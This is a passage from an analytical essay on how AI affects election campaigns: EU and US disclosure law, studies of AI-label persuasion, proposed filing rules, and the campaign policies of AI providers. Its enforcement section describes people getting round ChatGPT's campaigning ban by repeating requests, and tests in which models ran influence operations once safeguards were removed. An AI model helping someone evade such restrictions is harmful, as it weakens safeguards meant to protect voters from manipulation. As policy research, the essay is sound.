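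Firms that sell high-risk systems will have to assess the risks, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and register them in an EU database. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. But the law firm Cooley (2026) reports that on 24 July the EU published an amending law that extended the deadline. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the rules for this category will now apply from 2 December 2027, which is after France's next presidential election.

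Even when the rules apply, the database will mainly list systems, not the parties that use them. The principal's counterpart in France could learn that a firm sells a voter chatbot, but not that the governing party gets it at half price. General-purpose models don't fall into the category just because a campaign could use them, and the duties mostly fall on whoever turns such a model into a tool for influencing votes. A small party that built its own chatbot on an open-weight model might have to do the paperwork itself, while a larger rival could buy a system whose seller had already done it.

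### What American law reveals

US campaign law reveals much more about money than about AI. Campaigns must state who paid for their television spots, mass mailings and paid online advertisements, but federal campaign law doesn't require this notice to mention AI. The FEC decided in 2002 that short text messages could omit the notice because there wasn't room for it.

Spending reports are more useful. A candidate's campaign must itemise payments to anyone who receives more than $200 from it during the election cycle, with the date, amount and purpose. These reports let journalists count the candidates who had paid OpenAI in 2026. But an entry such as "software subscription" doesn't show which model the campaign used or whether it got a special price. When consultants buy AI, the reports usually show only the consultants' fees. The FEC accepted this practice in 1983, when it told Walter Mondale's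 presidential campaign that it needn't list its media consultants' payments to other firms.

California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids people to use a bot online to influence a vote if they intend to mislead voters about whether it is a bot in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. As enacted, the law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to private text messages. It also doesn't require a campaign to name its model or provider.

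By 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes. Most of these laws either required a label or banned deceptive fakes close to an election, and some have been challenged in court. Christopher Kohls made a parody advertisement with a fake Kamala Harris voice, then challenged a 2024 California law that restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, partly because the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video, and ruled in August 2025 that it violated free speech. He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove or label deepfakes, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

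Kohls did less well in Minnesota, where a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law. She found that the law didn't threaten him because his videos were obvious parody, so she didn't decide whether it violated free speech.

Deepfake laws may protect voters from fraud, but they can't show whether one candidate has better AI than another. Their trouble in court also doesn't mean that a rule about campaign records would fail too. The Supreme Court has been much more sympathetic to disclosure of political spending, and eight justices upheld disclosure requirements in *Citizens United*. Reporting an AI contract to a regulator is more like reporting a payment than putting a warning across a video.

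### Why an ad archive misses conversations

An archive works well for advertisements because thousands of people see the same ad, so the archive can store a single copy along with its price and audience. A conversation with an AI is different for each voter, and nobody else sees it.

When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms, for example, an archive of online advertisements could have recorded the invitation and the $199.74 it cost, but not the arguments the chatbot later made in private. A campaign that already has voters' phone numbers doesn't need to advertise. In Wisconsin, a group could text more than a million voters without buying an advertisement, so such an archive would have had nothing to record. It would also miss conversations in which voters ask a public chatbot about the candidates.

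Hackenburg and colleagues note that covert influence operations reportedly also use AI for two-way text conversations. As campaigns move from advertisements to conversations, an ad archive could give the false impression that they are doing less to persuade voters. Paid posts by influencers pose a similar problem, and Liberties, a European civil rights group, has proposed a separate repository for them.

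Publishing every conversation would fill the gap in disclosure, but it would intrude too far on voters' privacy. People tell chatbots about their debts, their illnesses and their arguments with their families, and removing their names wouldn't always hide who they were. Publishing the chatbot's instructions and the number of conversations would be safer, because these describe the campaign's behaviour rather than the voter's.

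### What labels do

Telling voters that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. The effect differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, which is indistinguishable from zero.

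The team chose policies on which few people held firm views. Older participants were an exception to the general result, since arguments labeled as AI-written persuaded them less than those labeled as human-written. But most people apparently judged the argument itself, whoever they thought had written it.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them, then imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them about it. The study, run in February and March 2026, varied whether the campaign used a person or an AI chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. On a seven-point scale, people in both countries rated AI outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They also rated the organisation behind it about half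 a point lower and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Using AI did not detectably change their stated willingness to take part in the conversation.

These two results are compatible because people can find an argument convincing and still resent the campaign for using AI to make it. Gallegos and colleagues measured people's views of a policy after they read a real message, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured people's views of a campaign without showing them any arguments. The same distinction may explain some of the conflicting results in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments. In one of them, people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, but that judgement doesn't measure how much their own opinions changed.

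Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both outcomes together in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but participants received different information about it.

| What participants were told | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| This is an AI | 13.1 |
| This is an AI, with its aim and its instructions | 6.3 |

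The plain AI label changed neither persuasion nor opinions of the campaign. It added almost no information, since at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its persuasive effect. It also made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

The plain label that the AI Act has required since August 2026, except where the use of AI is obvious, may therefore have little effect in a long, polished conversation. It could matter more in a short text message signed "Sarah", which a voter might easily assume came from a volunteer. The voter would learn from the label that the message came from an AI, and the campaign might face the penalty that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found.

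This gives campaigns a reason to hide what they are doing. If the incumbent holds 30,000 conversations with a two-point effect, she gains 600 voters. If disclosing her aim halves the effect, as it did in the experiment, she gains only 300 and loses some people's goodwill. A rival who lets voters think they are texting a volunteer avoids both losses unless someone finds out.

A rule that binds everyone removes that temptation for campaigns that obey the law, and it might narrow the gap between them. If the principal holds 6,000 conversations with the same model, the incumbent's lead from AI is 480 votes. Halving both effects would cut that lead to 240. These figures assume that votes respond like opinions on policy, which nobody has tested. The disclosure in the experiment also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, so a campaign that gave no such instruction might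 lose less of its persuasive effect.

### What a useful filing would contain

No government appears to require campaigns to report which AI systems they use and on what terms. The following imaginary filings show what such a rule could reveal about one month of the House race.

| Item | Incumbent | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Company A, newest model | Company A, newest model |
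| Special terms | Custom post-training | None; asked for post-training and was refused |
| Price of running the model | 3 cents per conversation | 5 cents per conversation |
| Conversations | 12,000 | 1,900 |
| Audience categories | Undecided renters, past supporters | All registered voters |

The discount saves the incumbent only $240, enough to recruit people for about 65 more conversations and hold them, at the $3.68 each that Chen and colleagues paid. The post-training could matter more, and the principal could use the filing to demand the same service. Most of the gap in conversations probably comes from the incumbent's better contact list, which equal terms wouldn't change.

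Campaigns should have to report AI they obtain through consultants, because otherwise the most important contracts would be reported only as consultants' fees. Providers should file reports too, so that a regulator can compare the two accounts, and because only a provider can fully list the campaigns it refused. Ordinary subscriptions on public terms could be exempt, so that a small campaign wouldn't have to hire a lawyer to report a $20 chatbot subscription.

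Campaigns have a fair objection to publishing everything at once. The principal would learn from the audience categories whom the incumbent considers persuadable, and could learn from a sudden rise in conversations where the incumbent is worried. Immediate publication would also hurt challengers, especially one who had found a group of voters the incumbent had overlooked. The provider, model, price and special terms reveal much less about strategy, so they should become public within a day, as under the equal-access rule, with exact figures rather than ranges. The regulator could keep the number of conversations and the audience categories confidential until after the vote.

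Protecting voters' privacy requires firmer limits. The filing should contain no names, phone numbers or transcripts, and its categories should be broad enough that nobody can identify the people in them. "Renters under 40" would usually be broad enough, but "patients of the Elm Street clinic" would not. With these limits, a filing can't show whether a chatbot lied. Campaigns could keep their transcripts for a limited time, and a court could order them to produce a sample if there was evidence of fraud.

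The regulator could also give incumbents an advantage. If a government could read its challengers' filings before they were published, it would know their plans, and a law meant to expose unequal access would create more of it. The EU regulation requires independent authorities for much of its enforcement, but formal independence may not be enough. It is safer to collect little and publish most of it promptly, so that officials know little that the public doesn't.

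American courts would probably require some of these limits. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state had collected far more than it used and had failed to keep the names confidential. A short filing with a clear purpose would be easier to defend in court.

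The duty on providers would be harder to defend than the one on campaigns. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish records of the political advertisements they carried. The judges worried that such requirements would lead publishers to drop political advertising, and Google had already stopped selling it in Maryland. An AI provider earns so little from campaigns that it might also stop serving them, so the filing would have to be short enough to keep their business worthwhile.

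## What AI companies forbid campaigns to do, and the exceptions

OpenAI already forbids much of what campaigns would most like to do with its models. A school principal running for office may use ChatGPT to plan her race, but she may not build a chatbot on an OpenAI model to talk to voters. Anthropic would let her build one on its models if the chatbot told voters it was an AI. Each company writes its own usage policy, enforces it on its own customers and can change it at any time.

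### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits political campaigning but doesn't define it. The definition is on a help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. OpenAI forbids scaled campaign messaging, its term for campaign content that someone produces or sends in volume for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The support may be direct or implied, and the rule applies to every user, including a volunteer with no official role.

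The principal therefore may not use OpenAI's models to write bulk emails or texts, run a public chatbot or work out which voter should get which message. Tailored messages are forbidden even if a person reviews them first. She may use the models for research, budgets, briefing papers and coding, and to draft a speech or script that a person will deliver. A challenger lacks the staff for most of these jobs, so she still gets much of the benefit of cheap AI, but not a cheap way to reach voters.

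The exemption for scripts favours whichever campaign has more people. If the incumbent has 200 volunteers who each make 30 calls, a script from ChatGPT reaches 6,000 voters. The principal's ten volunteers would reach 300 with the same script, and OpenAI forbids her to use its software to make up the difference.

### How Anthropic loosened its rules

Anthropic started out stricter than OpenAI is now. In September 2023, it barred businesses from using its models for targeted election campaigns, political advocacy or lobbying. *Updating our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic post from May 2024, announced a single set of rules for businesses and consumers. The resulting *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, barred everyone from using Claude to promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or to ask for votes or donations. Read literally, the policy barred students from asking for a persuasive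 essay in favour of a carbon tax.

A year later, Anthropic narrowed its blanket ban. It explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that users had found the ban an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, it prohibited only uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved "voter and campaign targeting".

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer mentions voter targeting. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Anthropic API Usage Policy* that this version took effect on 12 November 2026. That was nine days after the midterms, so the earlier ban on targeting covered the whole campaign.

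The remaining rules are mostly about deception. Campaigns may not send voters mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin, spread false information about candidates, invent endorsements or conceal who is paying for a message. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic also forbids creating supposedly independent websites to get chatbots to repeat their claims. A candidate could still publish hundreds of policy pages under her own name for chatbots to find.

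Some kinds of targeting may still break other rules. Anthropic forbids tracking people's online activities or associations without their consent, which would probably rule out searching voters' social media posts for signs of doubt about the incumbent. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also tells users not to have AI agents build profiles from people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". A campaign that sorted voters by illness or debt would almost certainly break this rule. It's less clear whether a campaign would break it by picking out renters from a list it already had.

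If Anthropic now permits ordinary targeting, both candidates in the House race benefit, but the incumbent probably benefits more because she has more voter notes for Claude to sort.

### One request to five companies

Suppose the principal wants to send 50,000 texts about housing costs, with different wording for renters, homeowners and people living with their parents. An AI would write all the versions, and a texting firm would send them. The table's entries for Google, Meta and xAI rely on Bernard, who compared the companies' election plans in June 2026.

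| Company | Do its rules allow the texts? | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Human review makes no difference |
| Anthropic | Probably | The texts must be accurate and must not hide the AI or the sponsor |
| Google | Unclear | Its election statement has no specific rules for Gemini |
| Meta | Apparently, if she runs Llama herself | Llama's terms prohibit disinformation |
| xAI | Unclear | It has no clear election policy |

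Anthropic's answer is only "probably" because its policy also forbids spam without defining it, and a voter who never asked for the text may well call it spam. Having to disclose the AI should make the principal's text only slightly less persuasive, since plain AI labels made almost no difference in experiments, though some voters may think less of her for using it.

Google's election statement covers deceptive advertising and manipulated media, and the company has separate election rules for YouTube. Bernard found nothing in the statement about how Google stops people from making deceptive content with Gemini. Meta's statement also left out safeguards for its chatbot and for Llama, its family of open-weight models. Perplexity, a smaller company that makes an AI search engine, prohibits use for political campaigns.

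The principal can't safely assume that a company with no published campaign rule allows campaign use. The company could still suspend her account under a general rule, without warning. With OpenAI's strict rule, she at least knows before she spends money that she needs another supplier.

At the rate Vector Political reported, roughly one conversation per hundred texts, she would get about 500 conversations. If each raised the chance of a vote for her by two percentage points, she would gain only about ten votes. The policies matter much more to a party that sends millions of texts, or to a candidate who has found a better way to get voters talking.

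### How well the companies enforce their rules

Washington Post reporters tested ChatGPT in late July and early August 2026 by asking for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the prompt around the start of September, it refused, replying that it couldn't target political messages at a demographic group. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reproduces much of the Post's report.

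OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between. That wouldn't explain another of the Post's tests, in which ChatGPT wrote an email asking for donations to a particular candidate and then refused the same request later that day.

OpenAI's rule is hard to apply partly because it depends on how a campaign uses ChatGPT's answer. The company lets campaigns use ChatGPT for everyday writing, but an email to one donor looks much like an email to 100,000, and the chatbot has no access to the mailing list. It has to guess from the wording, and small variations in its reasoning could change the guess.

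When a chatbot refuses inconsistently, campaigns that keep asking get more help. If ChatGPT agreed to a forbidden request half the time, a campaign that tried three times would succeed at least once in seven cases out of eight, while a volunteer who accepted the first refusal would succeed in only half. Uneven refusals can also favour one party, as the neighbour-email test suggested.

People have been able to get round OpenAI's rules on campaigning for years. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a Post investigation that got round a campaigning ban OpenAI introduced in March 2023. At the time, the ban had an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". In Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations*, researchers report that they needed perhaps five minutes and an ordinary paid account to make personalised campaign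 advertisements.

The best-known cases in which OpenAI acted involved people who used its models openly. In 2023, the Washington company FiscalNote announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to help the lobbying and advocacy industry. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company’s pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, the claim disappeared from the release after OpenAI intervened. FiscalNote said it had never meant to break the rules.

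In the second case, in January 2024, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the super PAC behind the bot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. The bot was probably more useful to Phillips than a similar one would have been to Biden, who already had the presidency, a national staff and the party's support. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to help Biden.

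Campaigns that disclose what they do also run the greatest risk of losing their accounts. Two of the congressional candidates who paid OpenAI in the 2026 cycle wrote in their spending reports that they had used the subscription for advertising, so OpenAI would have found them if it had searched the public filings for violations. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that most people use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts but that nobody goes around saying so.

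OpenAI stepped up its monitoring before the midterms. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, describes an effort to catch models going rogue and people breaking OpenAI's terms. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that the operation also watched for misinformation and supported voters. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many campaign accounts it restricted, or whether they belonged to incumbents or challengers.

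Anthropic reported that in April 2026 it tested its models on 600 prompts about elections. The models were supposed to refuse the harmful half, such as attempts to create election misinformation, and help with the legitimate half, which included requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which is about one mistake.

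These scores measure how well Claude follows Anthropic's own rules. If Claude writes a batch of fundraising emails on request, Anthropic can count that as correct, while OpenAI would count it as a violation. A near-perfect score therefore isn't evidence that Claude is harder to use for campaigning than ChatGPT. It more likely indicates the opposite, because Anthropic wants Claude to help with honest campaigning.

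The models did less well in longer simulated conversations in which someone tried, step by step, to run an influence operation with fake people or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%, without the monitoring Anthropic uses with real customers. Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half with the safeguards off. Much of the protection therefore comes from refusals and monitoring, which a person running an open-weight model can often remove.

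Neither company's published results show whether it treats rival campaigns alike. Someone could test this by sending the same requests a hundred times each on behalf of incumbents and challengers from both parties, then comparing the refusal rates.

### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Large AI companies also have safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. Under a safety framework, a company can delay a model's release, whereas a usage policy restricts what customers do with the model.

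The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised not to release a model that was still rated high or critical after safeguards were added. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

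There was a reasonable case for this, because the framework is for catastrophes, and a persuasive chatbot is much less likely to kill thousands of people than a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But it means OpenAI relies more heavily on a campaigning ban that ChatGPT has applied inconsistently.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. But according to Bernard, Google has no published rule about using Gemini for honest campaign texts.

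Neither framework would do much for the principal. A slightly more persuasive model could win the incumbent a very close House race, but this would fall far short of severe, large-scale harm. Both companies designed their frameworks to judge how dangerous a model is no matter who has it, so the frameworks don't account for unequal access.

### Exceptions for partners and governments

OpenAI reserves the right to grant "specific partners" exceptions to some of its restrictions, case by case, when it thinks an otherwise prohibited use would benefit society. It gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as an example. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what it plans to do and what safeguards it would have. An exception applies only to the approved partner and use, and may require a written contract. OpenAI's policy doesn't include a promise to publish the exceptions, so a partner's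 rivals might never learn that it had one.

Anthropic has a narrower clause, under which it may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, to suit their public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the possible harms. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an Anthropic help page that appears to predate the current policy, gives the example of letting selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence. It states that all other restrictions remain, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship and domestic surveillance.

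That sentence is reassuring, but because it directly follows the intelligence example, it could be either a promise about every government contract or a description of that one arrangement. The help page also limits exceptions to models at a lower level of Anthropic's safety scale, a limit that the current policy doesn't repeat.

A government can ask for such terms because it has what the companies look for: a public mission, legal powers, some form of oversight and often a large contract. It may also be able to punish a provider that refuses, as the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic over limits on surveillance and weapons. The principal has no public mission in this sense, and her campaign will close in November. OpenAI's wording doesn't stop her from applying for an exception, but its only example concerns the state. Anthropic's clause is only for government customers, so she can't use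 it.

The incumbent's campaign can't use the exception either, because a campaign isn't a government agency. But a ministry might obtain special terms for a public purpose, such as analysing foreign intelligence, and then use the model in ways that help the governing party. Texting voters would be very different from that purpose, and no one appears to have documented a government using an exception to influence an election.

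A government may not need an exception, because OpenAI's definition covers messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Under that wording, a pensions ministry could use a chatbot to persuade a million people that its reform was fair, provided nothing in the conversation implied support for the governing party. An opposition party would break the rule if it used the same model to urge people to vote against the government over the reform. Under Anthropic's policy, both could make their case openly if they were truthful and disclosed their use of AI.

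OpenAI could narrow this gap by counting it as campaigning when a government chatbot defends contested policies close to an election. It would then have to decide which policies were contested, and the rule would have to let official helplines explain new benefits. It would be simpler for both companies to publish every exception that involves persuasion or voters' data, leaving out operational details that could endanger anyone. Rivals could then ask for the same terms, and an equal-access rule would require the provider to offer them.

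### Whether a ban levels the field

OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Mozilla Foundation quotes its earlier explanation that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion".

Researchers have since answered much of that earlier question. Talking with an AI can change people's opinions a good deal, but personalising the conversation adds little. This supports the ban on voter-facing chatbots better than the ban on sending mothers and pensioners different emails. The newer reason, time to adapt, is harder to test. OpenAI hasn't set a date or said what would count as having adapted, so the restriction could last for years or end before the next election.

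Wilson, the Republican strategist, told the Post that the rules can seem arbitrary because a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. One reason for the distinction is that a persuasive post may reach a hundred thousand people who can't question it, while a bad policy memo misleads only a few staff members who can. This is a stronger reason to restrict automated conversations than single posts, which a human could write in ten minutes.

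Another objection is that the ban moves the work elsewhere. Consultants expected more campaigns to hand AI-generated material to super PACs as the election approached, as they already do with negative advertisements. Katie Harbath, a former Meta executive who now runs a consulting firm, said campaigns typically give their riskier work to outside groups. OpenAI's rule covers those groups too, but a super PAC has less to fear from an embarrassing story than a candidate does. Candidates without a friendly super PAC can't hand off the work this way.

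Open-weight models are the biggest gap in the companies' rules. Suppose a conversation with a rented frontier model has a two-point effect on votes, one with an open-weight model 1.5 points, and one with a human volunteer one point. With AI, the incumbent can hold 30,000 conversations and the principal 6,000. Without AI, the incumbent can hold 3,000 and the principal 600.

| Situation | Incumbent's votes | Principal's votes | Incumbent's lead |
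|---|---|---|---|
| Both rent a frontier model | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| Every provider bans it and both use only people | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Only the incumbent runs an open-weight model | 450 | 6 | 444 |
| Only the principal runs an open-weight model | 30 | 90 | −60 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what each side does after the ban. If both candidates go back to using volunteers, the incumbent's lead almost disappears. If the incumbent's party has engineers who can run an open-weight model, her lead barely changes and the principal loses nearly all the votes AI would have won her. The last row could also happen, if an incumbent with a safe lead and a cautious lawyer avoids AI altogether while two programmers volunteer for the principal.

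The third row seems more likely than the fourth over many elections, because a national party can pay engineers to build one system and use it in every close race, while volunteers with the right skills turn up less predictably. The parties can also more easily improve an open-weight model. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train substitutes for its own, and Anthropic requires permission before anyone trains a model on Claude's. A party with thousands of its own recorded conversations can train a model without those outputs, but the principal would need them.

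For now, a ban by OpenAI alone has a much smaller effect than the table suggests, because the principal can go to Anthropic or another provider. Her main loss is the time it takes to switch. A ban by every leading provider would hurt her much more.

OpenAI would help challengers more if it set a numerical threshold for "scaled" and gave every verified campaign the same allowance of AI conversations with voters. This would work like a legal limit on automated contacts, but OpenAI could introduce it without waiting for a legislature. An incumbent could try to evade the limit by spreading the work across several texting firms, so OpenAI would have to require those firms to name the candidate they were working for.
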